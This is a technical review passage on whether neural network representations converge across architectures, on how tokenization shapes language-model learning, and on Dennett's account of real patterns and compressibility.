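Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. They grouped the models by performance on a range of tasks and found that representations were more similar within the best groups than within the weakest. They then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, which means the models shared an average of about 1.6 of ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong alignment.

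### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence:

- A network that has to do many tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from than one that has to do only a few.
- If there is one best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to approximate it, whatever its architecture.
- Deep networks favour simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly. Networks that could fit the data in many ways would then settle on the same simple one.

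The simplicity argument holds only if the same solutions are simple for different architectures. A general preference for compressible functions doesn't guarantee this. The argument from many tasks doesn't have this requirement, but it works only if very few representations are good for all the tasks.

Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence happens in an idealized world. In this world, every event produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones. A contrastive learner trains to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b becomes

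log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. The probabilities are the same for images and sentences, so both learners end up with the same similarities. Real captions leave out much of what an image contains, and many different sentences can describe the same image, so the proof does not apply to them directly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* also notes that there is no consensus yet (2026) on what real representations are converging to.

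Networks could also become more similar because of how people build them. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available hardware.

### Correcting for chance agreement

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger networks can look more similar just because they are larger. On a fixed number of inputs, the CKA between unrelated representations rises with width (the number of units). Depth can also raise the score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest result. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score.

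To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly reassign the captions to the images and repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and find a threshold τ that random pairings exceed at most 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

where s is the original score. If s is below τ, the calibrated score is zero.

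Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' performance ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The distances between neighbouring inputs also didn't match across models. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but they find little evidence of convergence on the overall arrangement of inputs. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The calibrated CKA correlation is still positive, so their results show that the global trend is much weaker but not absent.

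### Finer comparisons with more images

In a small sample, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If a collection has only one picture of a car, its nearest neighbour might be a truck for both a vision model and a language model. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption naming the same make of car for the language model, so the two would no longer match even though both are reasonable.

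In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by searching for neighbours in larger collections. With k = 10 neighbours, the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 captioned images to 0.008 with 15 million. When k was instead fixed at 1% of the collection, the score stayed about the same. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so collection size alone does not explain the drop. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

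They also found that the trend towards greater agreement levelled off in recent language models when they measured performance with tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer to ordinary text prediction.

The type of data seems to matter more than the model family. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed captions of images and compared how the models ranked the similarities between captions of the same class of object. Models from different families agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement between vision and language models was lower, and longer captions stopped increasing it after 100 to 250 words.

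### Neighbours, trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that mutual nearest neighbours and CKA differ in two ways. Mutual nearest neighbours compares small neighbourhoods, while CKA compares the whole arrangement. CKA also depends on numerical similarities, while mutual nearest neighbours depends only on which inputs are neighbours. Either difference could explain Gröger and colleagues' results.

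To separate the two, You et al. used minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with links of the shortest possible total length. In the example with five pictures, the trees of A, B and C all link cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to car, and car to truck. D's tree has only two of these four links. The score is the share of links that two trees have in common, so it covers the whole arrangement without comparing distances.

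After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than expected by chance. Tree overlap generally increased with model size, and it ranked the pairs almost the same way as mutual nearest neighbours did (rank correlation 0.968).

You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight if the two models disagreed about its length. The weight is

exp(−|log(d_A/d_B)|/τ),

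where d_A and d_B are the link's lengths after putting both models on a common scale. Here τ sets how strict the comparison is. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01. Average tree overlap fell to 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5% of its original value at these settings. The results for mutual nearest neighbours were similar (85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8%).

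A stricter comparison always gives lower scores, so the drop alone is not very informative. Scores also rose less with model size as the comparison became stricter, which is stronger evidence. You et al. conclude that models are converging on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on exact distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question the global part of this conclusion. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, so part of the tree is local. In the vision and language models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as mutual nearest neighbours with k = 1. The remaining links also matched more often than expected by chance, but the team found no clear evidence that this agreement grows with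 model size.

### Can calibration hide convergence?

Shi and colleagues also argue that Gröger and colleagues' calibration could have removed a real trend. They show that when one network's inputs are randomly relabelled, the expected CKA is

√(D_A D_B)/(n − 1),

where D_A and D_B are the effective dimensions of the two layers, roughly the number of directions in which their activations vary strongly. With 1,024 inputs, two layers with an effective dimension of 100 have an expected CKA of 0.10, and two with an effective dimension of 400 have one of 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, the expected score is k/(n − 1) for every layer.

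When researchers calibrate the highest score among all pairs of layers, the pair with the highest expected score tends to determine the threshold, and this may not be the pair that matches best. For example, if the highest CKA rises from 0.40 for a small model to 0.45 for a large one while the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the calibrated score falls from 0.33 to 0.27.

The table shows how CKA changed with language-model size in four families of transformers. The values are rank correlations, averaged over vision models.

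| Language-model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held only in Pythia, where CKA rose faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the networks, calibration never changed the trend's direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

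Their results are not strong evidence for global convergence either. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and three sizes line up in perfect order by chance one time in six. Calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, to −0.88, although they had predicted that the direction would stay the same. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, scaling the activations differently changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in mutual nearest neighbours from 0.84 to −0.92. So even the evidence for local convergence can depend on how researchers process the activations.

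### What a disagreement about distances means

Shi and colleagues rank the kinds of agreement by strength. Two networks with identical distances between inputs also have the same order of distances, and therefore the same nearest neighbours and the same trees. The reverse is not true, as networks A and C show. The idealized proof by Huh and colleagues predicts identical distances, but their main evidence comes from nearest neighbours, a much weaker kind of agreement.

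Two networks with the same architecture can still represent distances differently. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs at each finite sample size reached a CKA of 0.99. With weight decay, pairs reliably reached this level when trained on 4,096 or more examples.

The output layer can undo any reversible stretching of the representation, so networks with differently stretched representations can produce the same outputs. Without weight decay, the stretching depends on the initial weights. If the distances within a transformer's representation differ from those within a recurrent network's, the cause may be this stretching, so the difference does not by itself show that their architectures led them to learn different features.

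### Transformers and Mamba

Each of the 204 pairs in the studies by Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues combines a vision transformer with a transformer language model. The models differ in training data, objective and size, but they all use attention.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of architecture. It compares Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a version of Mamba with about 130 million weights. Both models were trained on the Pile, a text collection, and use the same tokenizer. Most of the difference in size comes from how they store their vocabulary.

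Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, the kind of feature dictionary that Thasarathan and colleagues learned for ViTs. They trained one with 24,576 features for every layer. They then ran a million tokens of text through both Pythia and Mamba and, for each Pythia feature, looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it.

The average correlation between features in Pythia and Mamba was 0.74. Comparing Pythia with a second Pythia model, trained with a different random seed, gave 0.76. Comparing two sets of sparse autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model gave 0.81. Most of the mismatch between Pythia and Mamba therefore comes from the autoencoders and from random variation in training, since switching from the second Pythia model to Mamba lowered the average by only 0.02. Individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba had almost no similarity, so the shared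 features appear only when researchers look for combinations of neurons.

The small difference may understate the effect of architecture. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so features from the first Pythia model had twice as many possible matches in Mamba as in the second Pythia model. Choosing the best match from a larger set tends to raise the score, as does searching for the best pair of layers. The autoencoders may also miss rare features that differ between the models.

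Some types of features also matched better than others. The best matches, with correlations close to 1, were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two matched features responded to the same theme but differed in how strongly they responded to each example. Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so their lower correlations are not necessarily due to architecture. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning.

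Features tended to appear at the same relative depth in Pythia and Mamba. A feature in layer 6 of Pythia, for example, was most likely to match one around layer 12 of Mamba. Wang and colleagues obtained similar results with RWKV, another recurrent language model.

### The same algorithm with different parts

Wang and colleagues also compared how the models continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B and A then appears again, a language model often predicts B. Transformers do this mainly with two attention heads. One records which token came before each position, and the other uses this record to find the token that followed the earlier A.

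Mamba has no attention heads. Wang and colleagues found its mechanism by replacing selected activations with those from a text with a different pattern and measuring how much the prediction changed. Layer 17 had the largest effect. A short convolution in that layer combines A and B and writes them into the recurrent state one position after B. When A appears again, the model retrieves B from that state. Wang and colleagues do not know why the writing is delayed by one position.

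Both models thus store B together with the token before it and use that token to look B up. Their algorithms match, but the models do not necessarily perform equally well, as the phone-number test showed. Wang and colleagues describe the similarity between the mechanisms but do not measure it.

Many features match despite this difference, perhaps because the architectures differ mainly in how they move information between tokens. They may learn similar features for everything else. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Yoo, 2026) finds that in both transformers and Mamba, a transformation applied to each token separately accounts for most of the change that each layer makes to its input.

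### Shared training data

Two networks trained on the same text could learn the same features because of the text, whatever their architectures. Wang and colleagues varied the architecture and kept the data the same, so their design can be used to estimate the effect of architecture, but not how many features would still match if the two models had trained on different texts. That would require comparing models with the same architecture and different data, and ideally a third comparison in which both differ.

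Few comparisons of features change only the architecture. In vision, Raghu and colleagues' comparison of ResNets and vision transformers comes closest. Neither that study nor Wang and colleagues' tested whether the two architectures become more alike as both grow. The 78 vision models in Huh and colleagues' study differed in training data and objective as well as architecture, so any of these could explain their growing similarity.

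*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that language models from different families represent numbers with waves of the same main frequencies. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, LSTMs, linear recurrent networks and even classical word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

Networks can share a period but represent different information. For example, a unit that follows cos(2πn/10) repeats every ten numbers but has the same value for 1 and 9, so it isn't enough on its own to identify a number's last digit. In *Convergent Evolution*, all the model types had the periodic pattern, but only some represented numbers in a way that let a linear classifier find the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10.

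Whether models learned this representation of numbers depended on the architecture, the data, the optimizer and the tokenizer. They could learn it from ordinary text, using the words and other numbers that appear near each number. They could also learn it from addition problems, but only when the tokenizer split the numbers into several tokens.

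## How does tokenization change what a language model learns?

A tokenizer cuts text into the units that a language model reads and predicts. How the text is cut affects which patterns the model learns, how much probability it gives to particular words and how well it does arithmetic. Tokenization need not limit what the model can express, because one can convert probabilities over tokens into probabilities over characters. In the most extreme experiment, transformers learned nothing from text in one lossless encoding, but learned well when the encoder was reset every 16 bits. Models that work on raw bytes match tokenized ones in some comparisons, but they need to group the bytes somehow to be efficient.

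### Byte-pair encoding on five words

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) or a close relative. BPE starts from single characters or from bytes, the 8-bit units in which computers store text. It merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. The table shows four merges on the text "low lower lowest slow slower", with slashes between the words.

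| New token | Text after the merge | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | l o w / l o w e r / l o w e s t / s l o w / s l o w e r | 24 |
| lo | lo w / lo w e r / lo w e s t / s lo w / s lo w e r | 19 |
| low | low / low e r / low e s t / s low / s low e r | 14 |
| lowe | low / lowe r / lowe s t / s low / s lowe r | 11 |
| lower | low / lower / lowe s t / s low / s lower | 9 |

At the start, "lo" and "ow" both occur five times, so either could have been merged first. No merge crosses a slash, because tokenizers usually split text at spaces before merging. A model trained on ordinary spelling is therefore given the word boundaries and doesn't have to learn them, as *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) points out.

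BPE encodes a new word by applying the same merges in the same order. It cuts "slowest" into s, lowe, s and t, and "flower" into f and lower. These tokens don't show that "slower" is related to "slow" while "flower" is unrelated to "low". The model receives low and lower as separate entries in a list and has to learn from their contexts that they are related. Spelling is a pattern inside tokens, so the model can only learn it indirectly.

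A different merging rule would hide different patterns. WordPiece, another common tokenizer, scores each pair by dividing its count by the product of the counts of its two parts. On the five words, it would start by merging "er" or "st", because r always follows e and t always follows s. BPE split "er", a real suffix, when it created "lowe".

### A compressor fixed before training

Without the spaces, 24 letters from an alphabet of seven take 67 bits. Nine tokens from a vocabulary of 11 take 31 bits, and the list of four merges takes another 25 because each merge is a pair of existing tokens, for a total of 56 bits. BPE is therefore a two-part code with the merge list as its model.

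On real text, a tokenizer does a large share of the compression. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) reports that a model using only the overall frequency of each byte needed 4.60 bits per byte of English web text. A model using only the overall frequency of each token, from a vocabulary of 32,000 subword tokens, needed 2.44 bits per byte. Neither model used context, so the tokenizer cut the code length by nearly half before a network learned anything.

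Developers choose the tokenizer before they train the language model, and training cannot change it. For Kolmogorov complexity, tokenization is another change of encoding, which a universal machine can undo with a short program, but a network has to learn how to undo it from data.

### Frequencies of symbols and frequencies of tokens

Tokenization can make a hard pattern easy to learn by capturing it within individual tokens. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran, 2024) trained transformers on random strings of 0s and 1s in which each symbol differed from the one two places back with probability 0.8. A model that uses this rule needs 0.72 bits per symbol, while one that uses only the frequencies of 0 and 1 needs 1 bit, because both are equally common.

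Transformers trained on the raw symbols ended up with a loss of about 1 bit, whatever their depth, width or number of attention heads. They predicted 0 with a probability equal to the share of 0s in the sequence so far. With a BPE vocabulary of only ten tokens, transformers with as little as a seventieth of the weights came close to 0.72 bits.

Rajaraman and colleagues examined one of the tokenized transformers, which had 20 tokens, and found that it predicted almost the same probabilities for the next token regardless of the context. It was still using only frequencies, now of tokens, so it had not learned the rule in the way one might expect.

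A simpler source shows why this works. Suppose each symbol differs from the previous one with probability 0.8, and a tokenizer cuts the string into blocks of r symbols, with a separate token for each possible block. Token frequencies then capture every dependence within a block and miss only the dependence between consecutive blocks. The loss is 0.72 + 0.28/r bits per symbol, so it falls to 0.75 with blocks of ten symbols.

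Storing every possible block quickly becomes impractical. If symbols switch with a probability of only one in a thousand, getting within a factor of two of the optimal loss takes blocks of about 87 symbols, and there are about 10^26 of those. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a tokenizer that learns its vocabulary from data needs far fewer tokens. With a vocabulary of d tokens, the best model based on token frequencies has a loss of at most

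(optimal loss) / (1 − ε), where ε = ln(1/δ) / (0.99 ln d).

Here δ is the smallest probability with which any symbol follows any other. For the source that rarely switches, about a million tokens are enough for a factor of two.

The theorem assumes that δ is greater than zero, that the source is a Markov process (one in which only a fixed number of preceding symbols matter) and that the test text is very long. It holds for a tokenizer derived from the Lempel-Ziv-Welch compression method. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for a modified version of BPE, but standard BPE can fail after an unlucky training sample. For example, a source that usually repeats the symbol two places back produces long runs of 0000, 1111 and 0101. If the sample contains only alternating runs, BPE builds long tokens for those and encodes most of the others symbol by symbol.

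Transformers can learn such sources without tokens. Rajaraman and colleagues cite work by Edelman and coauthors (2024) in which transformers trained on raw symbols learned sources where each symbol depends on the one before it, after a long phase of using symbol frequencies alone. For longer dependencies, Makkuva and coauthors (2024) got transformers to learn the rule by shortening the context they could attend to. The failure therefore comes from training under particular settings. It also doesn't carry over to English, where the byte-level transformer with 3 million weights in *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* reached 1.46 bits per byte, far below the 4.60 obtained from byte frequencies alone.

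### Which digits share a token

Where a tokenizer cuts a number can matter even when the vocabulary stays the same. GPT-3's tokenizer used plain BPE, which gave some three-digit numbers their own token and cut others into pieces with no clear pattern. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every string of one to three digits and cut longer numbers into groups of three from the left. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) compared this with grouping from the right, enforced by adding commas.

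| | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

In the right-hand column, each group in the sum depends on the two groups above it and a carry. In the left-hand column, 830 plus 352 plus a carry is 1183, but the first token of the answer contains only 118, and the 3 is in the next token.

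The models added pairs of numbers with seven to nine digits after eight worked examples. Grouping digits from the right raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Most of GPT-3.5's errors with grouping from the left occurred when the sum was longer than both numbers, as in the table. It got only 8.25% of these problems right. In nearly all the others, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, displaced into the next token, was wrong.

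Singh and Strouse found that separators such as # worked about as well as commas, so the familiarity of commas from ordinary text doesn't explain the improvement. Separators also add tokens, which give the model more steps in which to compute, but this doesn't explain it either, because adding tokens without changing the grouping didn't help. When the prompt led GPT-3.5 to rewrite the problem with right grouping before answering, it did nearly as well as when it received the problem in that form.

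The weights were the same in both conditions, so this experiment measures how a trained model handles two encodings of one problem, not what the model would have learned with a different tokenizer. The models are also from 2023. The gap narrowed in a later version of GPT-4 but widened again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume was smaller. They suggest that larger models are better at overriding the bias. The addition results in *Convergent Evolution* are better evidence of how the tokenizer affects learning.

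### One token or two

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model gives a word a higher probability because the word has its own token. Comparing words inside and outside the vocabulary would mix this effect with the effect of frequency, because BPE gives tokens to the more frequent strings. But BPE adds tokens one at a time and stops at an arbitrary number, so Lesci, Meister and colleagues ran it past that cutoff to find which tokens it would have added next. Strings just before and just after the cutoff have almost the same frequency, but the model receives those before it as one token and those after it as two. A sudden jump in probability at the cutoff is therefore an effect of tokenization.

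In a transformer with 57 million weights and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, strings just inside the vocabulary took an average of 11.1 bits to encode and strings just outside took 15.3. The difference of 4.2 bits corresponds to a factor of about 17 in probability. WordPiece had a similar effect. In models with 340 million and 850 million weights, the difference was about 1.4 bits, a factor of 2.7.

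Lesci and colleagues prove that the effect would be zero if training always produced perfect predictions, so the effect measures a failure to learn. An untrained network that assigns every token the same probability needs about 15 bits for a one-token string and 30 bits for a two-token string. Early training removed most of this difference in the small model, but the effect then grew slowly as predictions improved. In the larger models, it didn't seem to shrink during training either.

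The estimate applies to strings near the cutoff, which are fairly rare, and to small models trained mostly on English. It also doesn't show whether a larger vocabulary is better overall. A word with its own token is easier to predict, but the model may generalize less well from "play" to "plays" if each has its own token.

### Text that transformers could not learn from

If tokenizers help by compressing text, a stronger compressor might help more. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* tested this by using arithmetic coding and a byte-level transformer with 3 million weights to compress web text to 18% of its size. The researchers then split the compressed bits into tokens of 8 or 16 bits and trained larger transformers to predict the next token.

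The compression is lossless, so anyone with the small network can recover the text. At 2 bytes per weight, that network takes up about 48 million bits, compared with about 760 billion for the compressed text. The original and the compressed text therefore contain the same information, up to a negligible difference. The table compares results for transformers with 2 billion weights, in bits per byte of the original text.

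| Input | All tokens equally likely | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| subword tokens | 3.50 | 0.87 |
| arithmetic code | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| arithmetic code, reset every 16 bits | 3.01 | 0.94 |

Transformers trained on the arithmetic code did no better than chance at any size, so the 1.46 bits are entirely due to the small network that compressed the text. Since a transformer of the same size reached 0.87 bits on subword tokens, about 40% of the compressed text was still redundant, but the transformers found none of this redundancy. In Finzi and colleagues' terms, the encoding made structure that a transformer can otherwise extract appear random.

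To find the source of the difficulty, the researchers replaced the small network with a fixed table of byte frequencies. This didn't help, so the problem was the arithmetic coding itself. They also gave a transformer the compressed text followed by the original and had it predict the original. It predicted 76.98% of the bytes correctly, compared with 76.86% for a model that never received the compressed version.

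Arithmetic coding is hard to undo because every symbol narrows the interval that determines the later bits. In one test, researchers put different words in front of the same sentence. This changed only the first few tokens with subword tokenization, but changed tokens throughout the sentence with arithmetic coding.

Resetting the encoder whenever the next character would take it past 16 bits solved most of the problem. Each window is then encoded independently of earlier text, so if each 16-bit window becomes one token, a given token always stands for the same characters. This compresses the text much less, but the larger transformers learned from it and reached 0.94 bits per byte. At every size tested, transformers trained on these tokens beat those trained on raw bytes.

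Longer windows were harder to learn from. With 64-bit windows of eight tokens each, a transformer learned to predict the first tokens in each window before it learned to predict the later ones, and its accuracy fell for tokens more than about 32 bits into the window.

Even short windows gave worse results than subword tokens for models of the same size, perhaps because the windows cut the same word in different ways. In a sentence that contains "elephants" three times, the subword tokenizer always cut the word into "elephant" and "s", while the 16-bit windows cut it three different ways, one of which was "eleph" and "ants".

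All the networks in this study were transformers. Decoding an arithmetic code requires updating a state at every step, which recurrent networks often learn to do from fewer examples than transformers. The results therefore show that the code is very hard for transformers to learn, but another architecture might do better.

### From tokens back to characters

A token model already defines a probability for every string of characters, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell the string. GPT-2's vocabulary allows 78 such sequences for "Hello, world". The one that the tokenizer would produce has by far the highest probability, but the others also contribute to the sum.

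People don't normally compute this sum when they use a language model, and leaving it out can change the model's predictions. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the", the start of a proverb that ends "one-eyed man is king". The model continued with "one" with probability 0.98. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability fell to 0.0000005. GPT-2 normally receives a space and the following word as a single token, so a prompt ending in a separate space is unlike its training data.

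Given the prompt "Hello, worl", the standard method cuts off "l" as a separate token, which leads to the misspelling "worlwide". Vieira and colleagues avoid this by summing the probabilities of every token sequence that begins with the characters in the prompt and stops as soon as it covers them all. The last token may extend beyond the prompt. For this prompt, there are 36,608 such sequences, and the one ending in the token for "world" accounts for 98% of the probability, so the most likely next character is "d".

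The full sum can have very many terms, but a search that keeps only a few of the most probable sequences at each step approximates it well. In tests on four models with 1 to 14 billion weights, keeping about eight sequences gave most of the benefit. This method also encoded Wikipedia text in significantly fewer bits per byte than the standard tokenization did. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) uses a similar conversion to train one model on the predictions of another with a different tokenizer.

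The conversion shows that a model trained on tokens also defines a distribution over characters. It also corrects some errors that come from how people use the models. But it works on a model that is already trained, so it can't supply patterns the model failed to learn. For a transformer trained on text compressed by arithmetic coding, the resulting distribution over characters is no better than the one from the small network that compressed the text.

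### Models without a fixed vocabulary

Byte-level models don't need a separately trained vocabulary, but text has about four times as many bytes as tokens, so running a large transformer on every byte takes a lot of compute. Many recent models therefore group the bytes into patches. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) describes a design in which an encoder processes the bytes, a trunk with most of the weights processes the sequence of patches, and a decoder then predicts the individual bytes.

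Some models use patches of fixed length. The Byte Latent Transformer, according to *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), varies patch length based on entropy, or how uncertain the next byte is. H-Net learns during training where to place the boundaries. One drawback of patches is that the trunk's most recent output may date from several bytes before the one the decoder is predicting, a delay that *Scratchpad Patching* calls patch lag. Replacing the tokenizer with patches therefore changes the bias that comes from grouping but doesn't remove it.

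Byte-level models have caught up with tokenized ones in some comparisons. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the Byte Latent Transformer work as showing that models with entropy-based patches can surpass tokenized ones when trained with about 10^22 arithmetic operations. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) finds that the disadvantage of using bytes depends on the training objective. Models that predict text from left to right largely overcome it as they grow, but masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden parts of a text, remain substantially worse with bytes even with equal computation. A likely reason is that hiding scattered bytes breaks up the neighbouring characters needed to recognize a word.

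The outcome can also depend on how researchers score the models. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compares two models with 350 million weights, one with fixed byte patches and one with BPE. Both trained on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order, and their computation differed by about 2%. On computer code, the BPE model clearly led, at 0.600 bits per byte, when researchers scored both models on matching stretches of text. On windows of 2,048 bytes, which exceeded the context length it had trained on, its score rose to 0.843 bits per byte and it appeared to lose.

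Delétang and colleagues found that byte-level models beat tokenized ones at medium and large sizes. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* raises the related concern that their test used stretches of 2,048 bytes, which is shorter than the text the tokenized models could use as context. The test therefore didn't measure the benefit of the tokenized models' longer contexts.

Byte and token models may differ less in which text they predict well than their losses suggest. In *Byte Language Models* (2026), a byte-level model with a billion weights needed less than 0.1 bits for 57% of bytes and more than 4 bits for 7%. A comparable subword model had fewer such extreme losses. But when the researchers added up the byte model's losses over the bytes in each subword token, the two distributions nearly matched, so most of the difference came from how the text was grouped.

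Learned boundaries seem to resemble word boundaries, although the evidence is limited. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* notes that spikes in uncertainty about the next byte tend to coincide with breaks in meaning. According to *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text*, the segments learned by another model, MANTa, appear to follow the boundaries of words and of meaningful parts of words. Written English makes word boundaries easier to learn because it marks them with spaces, and the letter after a space is often hard to guess. The 16-bit windows, which hold roughly equal amounts of information, have almost no relation to word boundaries, so a segmentation can be learnable without resembling words.

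## Are patterns still real if their compressibility depends on the observer?

A pattern can be real even if only some observers can use it to compress data, but compressibility alone is too weak a test of reality. For any finite string, someone can invent a language in which it has a short description. Philosophers have tried to strengthen the test by requiring successful predictions, excluding redundant patterns, or counting the interpretation needed to see a pattern as part of its description. Each requirement rules out some spurious patterns, but all of them still depend on the choice of language.

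### Dennett's bar codes

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks whether beliefs are real even if no structure in the brain corresponds to each one. He argues that beliefs are patterns in people's behaviour, and that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data. He illustrates this with six pictures, frames A to F, each with ten rows of 90 dots. The same program produced all six by printing alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, which gives five black bars, and adding different amounts of random noise. In frame D the bars are almost perfect, while frame F looks random.

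A verbatim copy of a frame takes 900 bits, one for each dot. A shorter description of frame D would give the rule for the bars and then list the dots that break it. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern exists in the data if there is a description shorter than the verbatim copy, whether or not anyone can think of that description. The same program printed frame F, but F contains no bar pattern because listing the exceptions takes as much space as copying the frame.

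How noisy a pattern can be and still be compressible depends on the code for the exceptions. The table compares a code that lists each wrong dot's number with one that numbers every possible set of wrong dots and gives the number of the actual set. Both columns leave out the rule for the bars and the roughly 10 bits needed to state how many dots are wrong.

| Dots with the wrong colour | Listing each dot (bits) | Numbering the sets (bits) |
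|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 90 | 70 |
| 90 (10%) | 900 | 418 |
| 225 (25%) | 2,250 | 725 |
| 450 (50%) | 4,500 | 895 |

When a quarter of the dots are wrong, the simple list is more than twice as long as the frame, but the better code is still shorter than the frame. The criterion requires only that some shorter description exists, so the bars count as real.

Observers may still fail to notice them. Human eyes find the bars easily because the visual system detects edges. Dennett points out that the same bits could look random if we cut them into groups of four and wrote each group as one of 16 symbols. Without noise, the first row would begin FFC00FFC00, and a careful reader might spot the repetition, but noise would make it much harder to find. Similarly, transformers could not extract the regularities in text encoded with an arithmetic code. An observer's knowledge also affects which patterns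 they notice. Expert chess players remember positions from real games far better than random arrangements of the same pieces, while novices find both equally hard.

Two observers can also find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a high error rate, while Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise. Brown makes fewer errors but works harder for each prediction. If they bet on what comes next, both do better than chance, so there may be no reason to call only one of their patterns real.

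Suppose Jones's pattern takes 50 bits to state and matches 75% of the dots, while Brown's takes 1,000 bits and matches 95%. Correcting the errors takes about 0.81 bits per dot for Jones and 0.29 for Brown. For one frame of 900 dots, Jones's description takes about 780 bits and Brown's about 1,260, which is more than the verbatim copy. For 10,000 dots from the same source, Jones's takes about 8,200 bits and Brown's about 3,900. Brown's pattern saves space only beyond about 1,400 dots, so whether it meets the criterion depends on how much data there is.

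Dennett thinks the same can happen when two people interpret someone's beliefs and desires. Their interpretations may work equally well overall but disagree about important decisions, with each interpreter treating their own errors as noise. He concludes that both patterns can be equally real, and that the choice between them is up to the observer.

### Any regularity is simple in some language

Dennett considers a language that names the six frames A to F. This seems to make every frame compressible, since one letter identifies it. He replies that a description has to belong to a general system, and a system that names all 2^900 possible frames needs names as long as 900 bits.

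This reply shows that a language can't give every frame a short name, but it doesn't stop a language from giving one to a particular frame. A small version of U_bad, the universal machine with a million coin tosses built in, could describe frame F as 0 and any other frame as 1 followed by its 900 bits. This language is completely general, yet frame F meets the criterion, and a similar language could be built for any other frame.

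One could reject this language because its designer had to see frame F first. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1950s example of "grue" avoids this objection. An object is grue if someone examines it before a future date t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after t.

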